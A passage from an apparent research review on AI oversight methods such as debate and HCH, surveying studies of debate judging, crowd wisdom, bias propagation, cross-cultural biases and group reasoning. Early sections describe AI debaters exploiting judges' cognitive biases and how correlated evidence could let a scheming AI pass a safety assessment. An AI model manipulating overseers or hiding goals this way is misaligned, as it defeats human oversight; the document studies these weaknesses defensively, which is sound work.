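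Longer debates have done better in at least one experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics in science and technology on which about half of their judges started with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Questioning a single AI system that argued for one side, right or wrong, made no significant difference. In a larger sample, keeping only judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments.

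But debaters can also exploit the way people judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used longer arguments, more jargon, logical fallacies or more emphasis on first impressions. Together these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so untested tricks might work less well. But debaters trained to win would similarly select tricks that change verdicts.

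### Evidence that fails together

Even accurate judgments about each piece of evidence can add up to a badly wrong conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider plans in which AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. Someone eventually has to combine all this research into an estimate of whether the next system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal.

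Ten papers might each suggest that an AI system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be misleading for the same reason. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the odds start even, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and in that case a scheming system would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one, the odds fall to about 10 to 1. That leaves a 9 percent chance of scheming, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

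Papers can be wrong together for reasons other than shared methods. AI agents may have the same training, and the human reviewers have biases in common. These links can be hard to find because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

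Current forms of debate aren't designed for this. A debater normally breaks a claim into smaller claims that together imply it, so once people have judged the parts, combining them is easy. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities, and combining them requires people to judge how far they depend on each other, which they may get wrong. Tolerance for errors helps only up to a point. In the earlier example, Alice had 700 of 1,000 answers and could lose 100 without changing the outcome. If one false assumption affected 300 of them, the true count would be 400, and she would win a debate she should lose.

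As a partial remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have fewer links to assess and could examine each study more closely. But if the original papers all relied on a false theory, the new studies could score well and still repeat the mistake.

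### When a minority knows better

Majority voting uses only part of what people know. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask each person to predict how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because it is a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no" but expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict many "yes" votes, and "no" wins because it gets more votes than predicted.

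Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The table shows their model of ideally rational respondents, with percentages rounded.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
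| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only these can get both right. The predictions differ because people know how the vote would go if each answer were true, but not which answer is true. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95 percent would say yes, and if it were not, 67 percent would. Everyone's prediction lies between these figures, so the actual vote of 67 percent is lower than everyone predicted. For Columbia, 67 percent would say yes if it were the capital and 17 percent if it were not, so a vote of 67 percent is higher than predicted.

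Across 490 questions put to people, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting, including 48 percent fewer on state capitals and 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. It also helped with art prices. A typical art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge over again for each voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50 to about 25 percent.

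The rule works only if some people have better information and people's predictions reflect what others know. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it finds the best answer given the evidence available to the group, so it can't find an answer that nobody has evidence for. Copies of one person would be useless because they would all give the same answer and expect the others to do the same. A mixed pool is more likely to include an informed minority.

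A minority can be larger than expected without being informed, though. If 10 percent of people believe in a conspiracy and everyone expects the figure to be 5 percent, the conspiracy is the surprisingly popular answer. Moral questions carry the same risk, because a minority may be ahead of its time or mistaken, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases if people's answers don't depend on evidence. The rule can also fail when there are more than two possible answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example with three in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong.

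### Reducing bias as people pass answers on

In HCH, people build on answers from other nodes, so a bias can grow as it moves through the tree. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, measured this effect and tried to limit it. They showed participants 100 green and blue dots for one second and asked which colour was more common. Participants earned money for correct answers, and some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. Those participants had a reason to hope for that colour but no reason to report it falsely.

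In the social versions, groups of eight took part one after another, and each group saw the previous group's answers. In the first experiment (2,400 participants), seeing others' answers raised the accuracy of people with a favoured colour from 60.8 to 64.6 percent. It also made them choose that colour more often, because the answers they saw reflected both information about the dots and other people's bias.

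The researchers then changed which answers people saw. They estimated each person's bias from all of that person's answers and gave each answer a weight proportional to

p / q

where q is the probability that this person would give the answer, and p is the probability that someone with the target level of bias would give it. The next group saw a random sample drawn according to these weights.

Suppose an unbiased person would call a display green 60 percent of the time, but ten people who favour green each call it green 80 percent of the time. Eight say green and two say blue. Each green answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each blue answer gets 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weights total 6 for green and 4 for blue, so when answers are sampled by weight to show to the next group, 60 percent are green on average.

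The table shows how often people chose the colour they were paid for. Without bias, the figure would be 50 percent.

| Experiment | Alone | Seeing others' answers | Seeing resampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.2% | 61.8% | – |
| Second, everyone in a network favours one colour | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Third, more biased people's answers spread more | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Resampling removed most of the added bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy. In the second experiment, people were right 57.4 percent of the time alone, 63.0 percent after seeing others' answers and 62.1 percent after seeing resampled ones. Simulations suggested resampling would also work in larger and less regular networks. However, Hardy and colleagues warn that people may be harder to influence on subjects tied to their identity.

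The method requires a target bias, but nobody needs to know the right answers. Hardy and colleagues could set the target to zero because equal numbers of participants favoured green and blue. For other cases, they suggest using the population's average bias. In a tree of copies, that average is the template human's own bias, so resampling would change little. A mixed pool provides a better target, but its average still contains any bias that everyone shares.

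Removing that bias as well requires outside information about its size, such as records of how long past building projects really took. Most moral questions have no such records.

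## How much of human error is shared across cultures

Psychologists have repeated many bias experiments in dozens of countries, which should help separate shared errors from cultural ones. But most of these experiments measure an average effect, and a bias can have the same average effect in every country even if it leads only a minority of people in each country to a wrong answer.

A bias can appear in every country without leading most people to the wrong answer. Suppose a misleading phrase raises the share of people who answer a question wrongly from 20 to 40 percent in each of fifty countries. Psychologists could fairly call this bias universal, but 60 percent of people in every country still answer correctly. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote in a large group would therefore nearly always be right. To predict how a group will vote, we need the share of individuals who err,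 which researchers often don't report.

Average effects matter more when a group averages its members' numerical estimates. If 40 percent of forecasters guess ten weeks too low and the rest are right on average, the average forecast is four weeks too low, no matter how many people join.

### Classic experiments repeated in 36 countries and territories

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments with 15,305 people, about half of whom took part in each one. Only 15 of the 28 gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. One of the failures tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. People predicted what share of a new phone's sales would be in their own region, and their average prediction was 50 percent when the phone was called P97 and 49 percent when it was called P17.

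Another experiment did replicate, but in the replication the effect was too small to change a majority vote. People imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and learned that another branch of the shop, 20 minutes away, sold one of them for less. The saving was the same in both versions. Klein and colleagues found that 49 percent would make the trip if the cheap item was on sale, but only 32 percent if the expensive one was. At least 17 percent of people would have answered differently if they had seen the other version. But in each version, most people declined the trip, so a majority vote would have given the same answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's original 1981 experiment, the figures were 68 and 29 percent, so the majority answer would have depended on the version.

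A third experiment found a bias that probably does affect most people. Participants read a student's essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the student had not chosen which side to argue. They then guessed the student's real opinion on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). The average guess was 11.0 for students who had to argue in favour and 4.5 for those who had to argue against. If the guesses roughly follow a bell curve, about four in five people guessed that the student agreed with the essay. Part of this may be reasonable, since a persuasive essay may be a sign of real conviction, and the effect was stronger among people who found the essay persuasive. The strength of the bias may depend on culture. In an earlier study with 49 Japanese and 58 American students, the Americans' guesses about writers on the two sides differed by 7.5 points and the Japanese students'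 by 2.3.

Klein and colleagues also replicated the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others would choose as they do. In one scenario, people who chose the first of two options thought on average that 69 percent of others would choose it too, while people who chose the second thought 43 percent would choose the first. A person's own choice is some evidence of what others would do, so this isn't plainly a mistake. When the effect does mislead, averaging the guesses of a mixed group partly cancels the error. If people split evenly between the options, the first group's average guess is 19 points too high and the second group's is 7 points too low, so the overall average is only 6 points too high.

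Klein and colleagues found little difference between samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies and samples from elsewhere. This is weaker evidence of universality than it seems. According to *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), the samples had little cultural variety and the project had little statistical power to detect cultural differences, although other ways of measuring culture led to much the same conclusions. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* also objects that the claims about culture came from an exploratory analysis of an oddly chosen set of effects. Of the 125 samples, 39 were from the United States and six from Africa, and participants were on average in their early twenties. Young people at universities in different countries may have more in common with one another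 than with older people in their own countries.

### Risk and waiting

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes how people's choices between gambles depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, someone may prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the same as the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility theory the preference should stay the same.

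In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of 13 comparisons between pairs of questions came out as they had in 1979, although most effects were smaller. On average, 47 percent of people's pairs of answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, 44 percent fitted both, and 9 percent fitted neither. So on a typical comparison, slightly fewer than half of people departed from expected utility theory as predicted. That share varied between comparisons, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so it was probably a majority on some of them.

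Participants who already knew about loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, made almost the same choices as everyone else. They were slightly less likely to choose as prospect theory predicts on only two of the 13 comparisons. If this holds more widely, telling overseers about a bias would do little to correct it.

The least reliable finding was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. It replicated in 73 percent of the tests across questions and countries. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* describes a study of 53 nations in which 94 percent of Italian participants showed this effect, and reports that it largely disappeared among people questioned in uncertain times. That study also found that the tendencies prospect theory describes varied widely in strength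 between countries. *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* reports that culture influences choices between described options, the kind used in tests of prospect theory, more than it influences choices people learn from experience. None of the 19 countries in the 2020 replication was in Africa, and two thirds of the participants had been to university.

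The evidence on choices over time covers more of the world. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) questioned 13,629 people in 61 countries, which hold about three quarters of the world's population. Participants chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, with amounts adjusted to local incomes, and the researchers looked for five kinds of inconsistency. One is present bias, as when a person prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one year.

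All five kinds of inconsistency appeared in every country, but the most common affected only 40 percent of people, the least common affected 11 percent, and 46 percent of people showed none. Differences between countries accounted for 2 to 8 percent of the variation in who was inconsistent. For these biases, a pool of overseers from one country would therefore contain nearly all the variety found worldwide. Replacing copies of one person with different people from the same country would add much more variety than bringing in people from other countries.

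A minority can still make a pool inconsistent, because the error here is a conflict between two answers. Most commonly, people discount future gains more than future losses. They would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. An impatient person should prefer to receive now and pay later, and a patient person should prefer to receive later and pay now. Suppose a pool of 100 has 30 consistently impatient members, 30 consistently patient ones, and 40 who want to do both now. If the pool votes on each question separately, it will choose to receive now by 70 to 30 and to pay now by 70 to 30, making the error that only 40 of its members make.

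| Members | Receive now or later? | Pay now or later? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 impatient | Now | Later |
| 30 patient | Later | Now |
| 40 inconsistent | Now | Now |
| Majority vote | Now (70 votes) | Now (70 votes) |

The pool makes the same mistake as the 40, even though the other 60 members are consistent. If 55 of the 100 were patient, they would win both votes, and the pool's answers would be consistent. So for errors like this, we also need to know how the people who don't make the mistake are divided. An overseer might also reasonably defend the pair of answers, for example because they dislike debt for its own sake.

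Impatience varies more between countries. On a scale from 0 to 19, average scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, and they were higher in countries with high inflation and inequality. Someone whose savings lose half their value in a year is sensible to take money now rather than wait for a larger sum, so a difference between countries doesn't necessarily mean that either culture is wrong. The choices were hypothetical, although the study cites evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real.

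### A bias that some hunter-gatherers lack

The people discussed so far could all fill in a questionnaire about money. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, by contrast, are hunter-gatherers who own little more than they can carry and share almost all their food. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo et al., 2014) tested 91 Hadza adults for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. The researchers gave each person one of two packets of biscuits at random and offered to exchange it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. Because the items were assigned at random, about half of the people should have wanted to trade if owning an item did not affect its value to them.

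In remote camps that tourists seldom reached, Hadza people traded 53 percent of the time. In camps near a village on the tourist route, where some Hadza sold bows and arrows to visitors, they traded only 25 percent of the time. The two groups had largely the same culture. Tourists brought not only trade but also new goods and a chance to watch how Westerners behave, so Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets alone caused the difference. They also mention a study in which experienced sports card traders showed no endowment effect, which suggests that people can unlearn it.

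Even in the camps near the village, the bias changed a minority of choices. If half of the people would have traded without it and a quarter did, it stopped about a quarter from trading. In the classic version with mugs and chocolate bars, about 90 percent kept what they had, so the bias changed about 40 percent of choices. People who barely care which lighter they have also lose almost nothing by keeping the first one.

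The estimate of 53 percent is imprecise because the remote group had only 45 people. But the result suggests that a bias found in many countries may not be universal. Nearly everyone in the larger studies grew up buying and selling, so a bias that comes from this experience would appear in every country they covered. By the definitions used here, it would be a cultural error that has spread across most of the world. Recruiting overseers from more countries would not remove it from a pool, but recruiting a few hundred people from remote camps might.

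### An illusion that nearly everyone sees

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan made a similar argument about vision in 2010, in the article that introduced the term WEIRD. Their example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Researchers had shown it to people in more than a dozen societies in the 1960s. American students saw a large difference in length, people in many other societies saw a smaller one, and the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, seemed to see almost none. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among walls and square corners learn to see the arrowheads as corners at different distances. Henrich and colleagues concluded that the illusion was a "culturally evolved byproduct".

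*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) argues that the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. Other animals are also subject to it, and it works with curves or dots in place of arrowheads. It also works by touch. When blindfolded people felt raised lines, one line had to be 30 percent longer than the other before the two seemed equal, compared with 28 percent by sight. People blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do.

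Amir and Firestone's most striking evidence comes from nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind since early infancy because of cataracts. Surgeons gave them new lenses, and within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine saw the illusion in every version they looked at. Henrich and colleagues objected that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and nobody had established how much the children could see as infants. Amir and Firestone reply that all nine children would answer this way by chance only once in 512 times, even before counting the repeated trials, and that a little sensitivity to light could hardly have taught them about the corners of rooms.

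They also find the older cross-cultural data inconsistent. In the early 1900s, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was weaker among the Toda, a herding people of India, than among the English. But he found it strongest among the Uráli and the Sholaga, two Indian forest peoples who should have been among the least affected if carpentry were the cause. Some researchers still report large differences between city dwellers and villagers in how they see other illusions, so whether culture affects vision more generally remains an open question.

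For a pool of judges, the direction of the illusion matters more than its disputed strength. People who see a weak illusion still see the same line as longer, so a thousand people judging by eye would vote for the wrong answer almost unanimously. Of the biases in this section, this one comes closest to an error that everyone makes. It is also unusually easy to correct, because people who have measured the lines with a ruler will give the right answer even though the lines still look unequal to them.

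### Trolleys in 42 countries

Moral judgments can't be checked against a physical measurement, but researchers can at least check whether people everywhere draw the same distinctions. The best-known test uses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander can push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Loop is in between, because the bystander diverts the trolley without touching anyone, but the body of the person on the other track stops it.

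*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers to trolley dilemmas from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81 percent would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) found that people in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all judged a sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Switch was more acceptable than Footbridge in all 45 countries that Bago and colleagues studied.

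In the largest study of the subject, the distinction appeared in every country, but on average fewer than half of people drew it. Each visitor to the website answered all three questions, so the averages set limits on how many people accepted the sacrifice in Switch and refused it in Footbridge. The share must be at least 81 − 51 = 30 percent, and can't be more than the 49 percent who refused in Footbridge.

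Klein and colleagues got a different result with people from many of the same countries. In their samples, 71 percent found the action in Switch permissible and 17 percent the action in Footbridge, so at least 54 percent of people would have judged the two cases differently. Their participants would clearly vote against pushing the man, while the website's visitors would be nearly tied. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the website's visitors chose what the bystander should do rather than judging what is permissible. Awad and colleagues also estimate that about a third of their participants were young men with a college education. They cite evidence that approval in cases like Footbridge has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990. The majority answer may therefore change over time, and if the question has a right answer, at least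 one generation's answer would then be an era-wide error.

Countries also differed in how readily people accepted any sacrifice. Acceptance was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 in the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse a sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which harms them more in places where relationships last for life. If so, some of the disagreement between countries reflects how risky it is to endorse a sacrifice openly, and a secret ballot might reduce that disagreement.

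Small communities don't differ from rich countries in a consistent direction. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to judge by the number of lives saved. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that farmers in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing some people to save more. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) agrees that the order in which people rank these dilemmas looks universal, but points out that Awad and colleagues had no direct evidence that it comes from basic thought processes rather than cultural norms.

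### Where intentions count for little

In rich countries, most people judge accidental harm less harshly than the same harm done on purpose. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, asked about wrongs such as theft and battery in eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and in two Western communities. The weight people gave to intentions varied greatly and was sometimes zero. Hugo Mercier notes in his post *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* that the islanders of Yasawa in Fiji judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional. According to a summary of the study in Medical Xpress (2016), every society took some account of intentions, motives and circumstances, but the two Western ones gave intentions and circumstances the most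 weight.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the pattern in large industrial societies may reflect fairly recent cultural norms. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* alleges serious weaknesses in their theory and method, but other evidence from Fiji agrees with them. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more severely than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. Prompting people to think about thoughts rather than actions changed the Yasawans' judgments more than the other groups'. The Yasawans may be able to weigh intentions well but not do so by default.

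This is the clearest case in which a pool from many rich countries would look unanimous and a wider one would not.

### Sorting the biases

The table sorts these tendencies by how widely researchers have found them. It includes moral tendencies, which may not be errors.

| Tendency | Evidence across cultures | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Found nearly everywhere** | | |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Strength disputed, direction the same | Nearly everyone |
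| Accepting Switch more than Footbridge | Every country tested | 30 to 49 percent in one study, at least 54 in another |
| Departures from expected utility | 19 countries, none in Africa | 47 percent on a typical comparison |
| Inconsistent choices over time | 61 countries | 11 to 40 percent for each kind |
| **Varies** | | |
| Endowment effect | Absent in remote Hadza camps | About a quarter in camps near tourists |
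| Excusing accidental harm | Weak or absent in some small societies | Depends on the society |
| Accepting the sacrifice in Footbridge | Differs between countries and samples | 17 to 51 percent |
| Impatience | Higher with inflation and inequality | Measured as an average |
| **Too little tested to place** | | |
| Reading real belief into an assigned essay | Large in a pooled sample, perhaps weaker in Japan | About four in five (estimated) |
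| Judging distant wrongs less harshly | Seven societies | Unclear |
| Giving animals too little weight | Not part of these studies | Unknown |
| Insensitivity to large numbers of victims | Not part of these studies | Unknown |
| Underestimating how long projects take | Not part of these studies | Unknown |

Among the tendencies in the first group, only the illusion clearly affects a large majority of people. On this evidence, many famous biases are universal in the sense that some people in every country have them, but a vote on a single question would often correct them. However, the evidence comes mainly from short questions with two possible answers, which psychologists did not choose to represent the questions that overseers of AI would face.

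The third group of tendencies matters most to the argument that no human committee is enough. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* comes closest to testing a moral blind spot. It compared five small-scale societies with two large ones and found that people generally condemned a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. If most people everywhere do this, a pool of overseers from twenty cultures would include members close to many different victims, but would still neglect victims distant from all of them, such as people not yet born.

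The trolley studies are only weak evidence about insensitivity to numbers. Most people in Switch count five lives as more than one, but they could still feel much the same about a thousand deaths as about a hundred thousand, and be willing to spend about as much to prevent either. If people in every country, on average, increase the amount they offer too slowly as the number of victims grows, a pool that averages those amounts will make the same error, even if some individuals don't.

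On the treatment of animals, researchers could usefully ask people in many societies, including herders, hunters and religious vegetarians, to compare specific harms to animals with specific losses to humans. The researchers would need to report how many people in each society gave the animals little or no weight.

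## Whether groups can reason their way out of an error most members share

When most members of a group make the same mistake, a majority vote repeats it. Some voting rules can overturn the majority by calculation, but they don't change anyone's mind. In a discussion, anyone who sees the mistake can try to explain it to the others, and a single person with a good enough explanation may be able to correct the group.

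### One person who can prove it

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

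Only 10 to 20 percent of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 70 to 80 percent solved it after discussing it in small groups in a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil. Maciejovsky and Budescu found a smaller gain in 2007, from 9 to 50 percent.

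Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins": if one member understands the problem, the whole group adopts that member's answer. If each person has a probability p of seeing the answer alone, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one who does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this with a majority vote in groups of five and with an intermediate case, in which a correct member persuades the group only if a second correct member supports them.

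| Chance that one person is right alone | Majority vote is right | Group is right if truth needs an ally | Group is right if truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| 20% | 6% | 26% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 66% | 92% |

When most people share an error, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer by majority vote, but its discussion is more likely to include someone who can point out the error. If only one person in 20 sees the error, a group of 45 has about a 90 percent chance of including someone who does.

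Copies of one person can also gain from discussion if that person's success varies from try to try. Suppose the person solves a puzzle on one try in five. The copies who fail would usually outvote the ones who succeed, but a copy who has solved it can show the others how. If the person makes the mistake every time, no copy can correct it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when members share the same incentives but disagree about something. Copies have identical incentives, but they disagree only when chance leads them to different answers.

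### Good arguments and confident people

The person with the right answer might persuade the others through a confident manner rather than a good argument. To rule out the effect of manner, Trouche and colleagues used printed arguments. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and most people wrongly say that the ball costs 10 cents instead of 5. Each student then read an argument from an earlier participant. Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

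A second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39 percent changed their minds after reading one argument for the correct answer. Those who had been most confident were just as likely to change as the rest. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only one of 26 people who had answered correctly.

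Finally, 98 students in Switzerland tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Excluding three groups whose answers the researchers could not classify, 22 percent of the students were right alone and 63 percent were right after discussion. All 11 groups in which at least one member had the right answer adopted it. In five of those groups, one member persuaded the others, who had all given the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer although no member had started with it. The students also learned something, since 39 percent then solved two new versions of the puzzle alone.

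Eleven groups is a small sample, and confidence did matter in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Other researchers found that the only person with the right answer may never mention it if they are unsure of it.

The format of the exchange also makes a large difference. A single printed argument persuaded fewer than half of the people who had the wrong answer, whereas face-to-face discussion, where people can ask questions and reply, succeeded in every group that had a correct member. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when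 they could only show each other their answers.

### When discussion makes a bias worse

Logic puzzles are an unusually favourable case for group reasoning. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, list four conditions under which a person can demonstrate an answer to a group. The members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information, and be able to recognize the right answer when they see it, and whoever has the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

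The members of a group can share a mistaken way of judging arguments, which makes the arguments for the wrong answer sound right to them. Galileo's inquisitors agreed that everything revolved around the Earth, so his evidence that Jupiter had moons did not persuade them.

Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins found this in 1990 with the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, someone might think that both rain and strong wind are more likely tomorrow than rain. The researchers tested people individually and then in groups of four.

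| Members who avoided the error alone | Groups that made the error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 90% |

In the counts that Kerr and colleagues reproduce, about 66 percent of individual answers and 73 percent of group answers contained the error. Having one member who knew better helped a group only slightly, and even groups in which everyone had known better made the error more than a third of the time.

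On many questions, neither side can prove its case, and the group usually adopts the view of its initial majority. This can enlarge a small bias. Suppose that a defendant's looks, which should be irrelevant, raise the share of jurors who would convict from 45 to 55 percent. If the initial majority always prevails in groups of eleven, the share of groups that convict rises from 37 to 63 percent, so a bias of 10 percentage points becomes one of 27. If the evidence is weak and the defendant's looks raise the share of jurors who would convict from 5 to 15 percent, almost no group convicts with or without the bias, so its effect practically disappears.

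Experiments with mock juries roughly fit this account. In a 1990 study by MacCoun, a defendant's appearance changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and 18 among juries of four. In a 1978 study by Kaplan and Miller, jurors were more inclined to convict when the defence lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did, but this bias vanished after ten minutes of discussion. Kaplan thought discussion had turned the jurors' attention back to the evidence. Kerr and colleagues point out that the cases in this study were one-sided, so a tendency for majorities to prevail would produce the same result.

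The mock juries also showed group polarization, the tendency of discussion to move people further in the direction they already leaned. Jurors given strong evidence against the defendant became surer of guilt, and those given weak evidence became surer of innocence. Polarization is harmless or even useful when the group's initial leaning is right. But if most overseers start by giving animals slightly too little weight, discussion could lead them to give animals even less.

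Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias. These studies covered 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Groups increased bias somewhat more often than they reduced it, but no pattern held across all the studies. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports similarly mixed results for majority rule, which worked well on some problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

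One of the successes is encouraging for HCH because it did not require people to meet. When people explain someone's behaviour, they should consider whether most others behaved the same way. In a 1990 study by Wright and colleagues, individuals ignored this information but groups used it. People also used it after just reading a transcript of another group's discussion, or a set of arguments that individuals had written. Wright and colleagues suggested that few people think of the point, but that it is convincing once someone raises it.

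Outside the laboratory, a good argument can take decades to persuade a profession. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, are optimistic about open discussion, because people who argue learn how good each other's evidence is. But they also describe how British doctors went on removing children's tonsils in the 1940s, although a Medical Research Council committee had concluded in 1938 that many of these operations were done for no good reason. Geologists rejected continental drift for 40 years. In both cases, members of the profession could talk freely, and the critics had evidence.

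### Moral discussion

Group members can't check a moral answer by turning over the cards, so the conditions for demonstration are harder to meet. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) compared individuals with groups on eight dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save more, including Footbridge. The groups gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to cause harm for a better total outcome. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* notes that Curşeu and colleagues got the same result with ten dilemmas.

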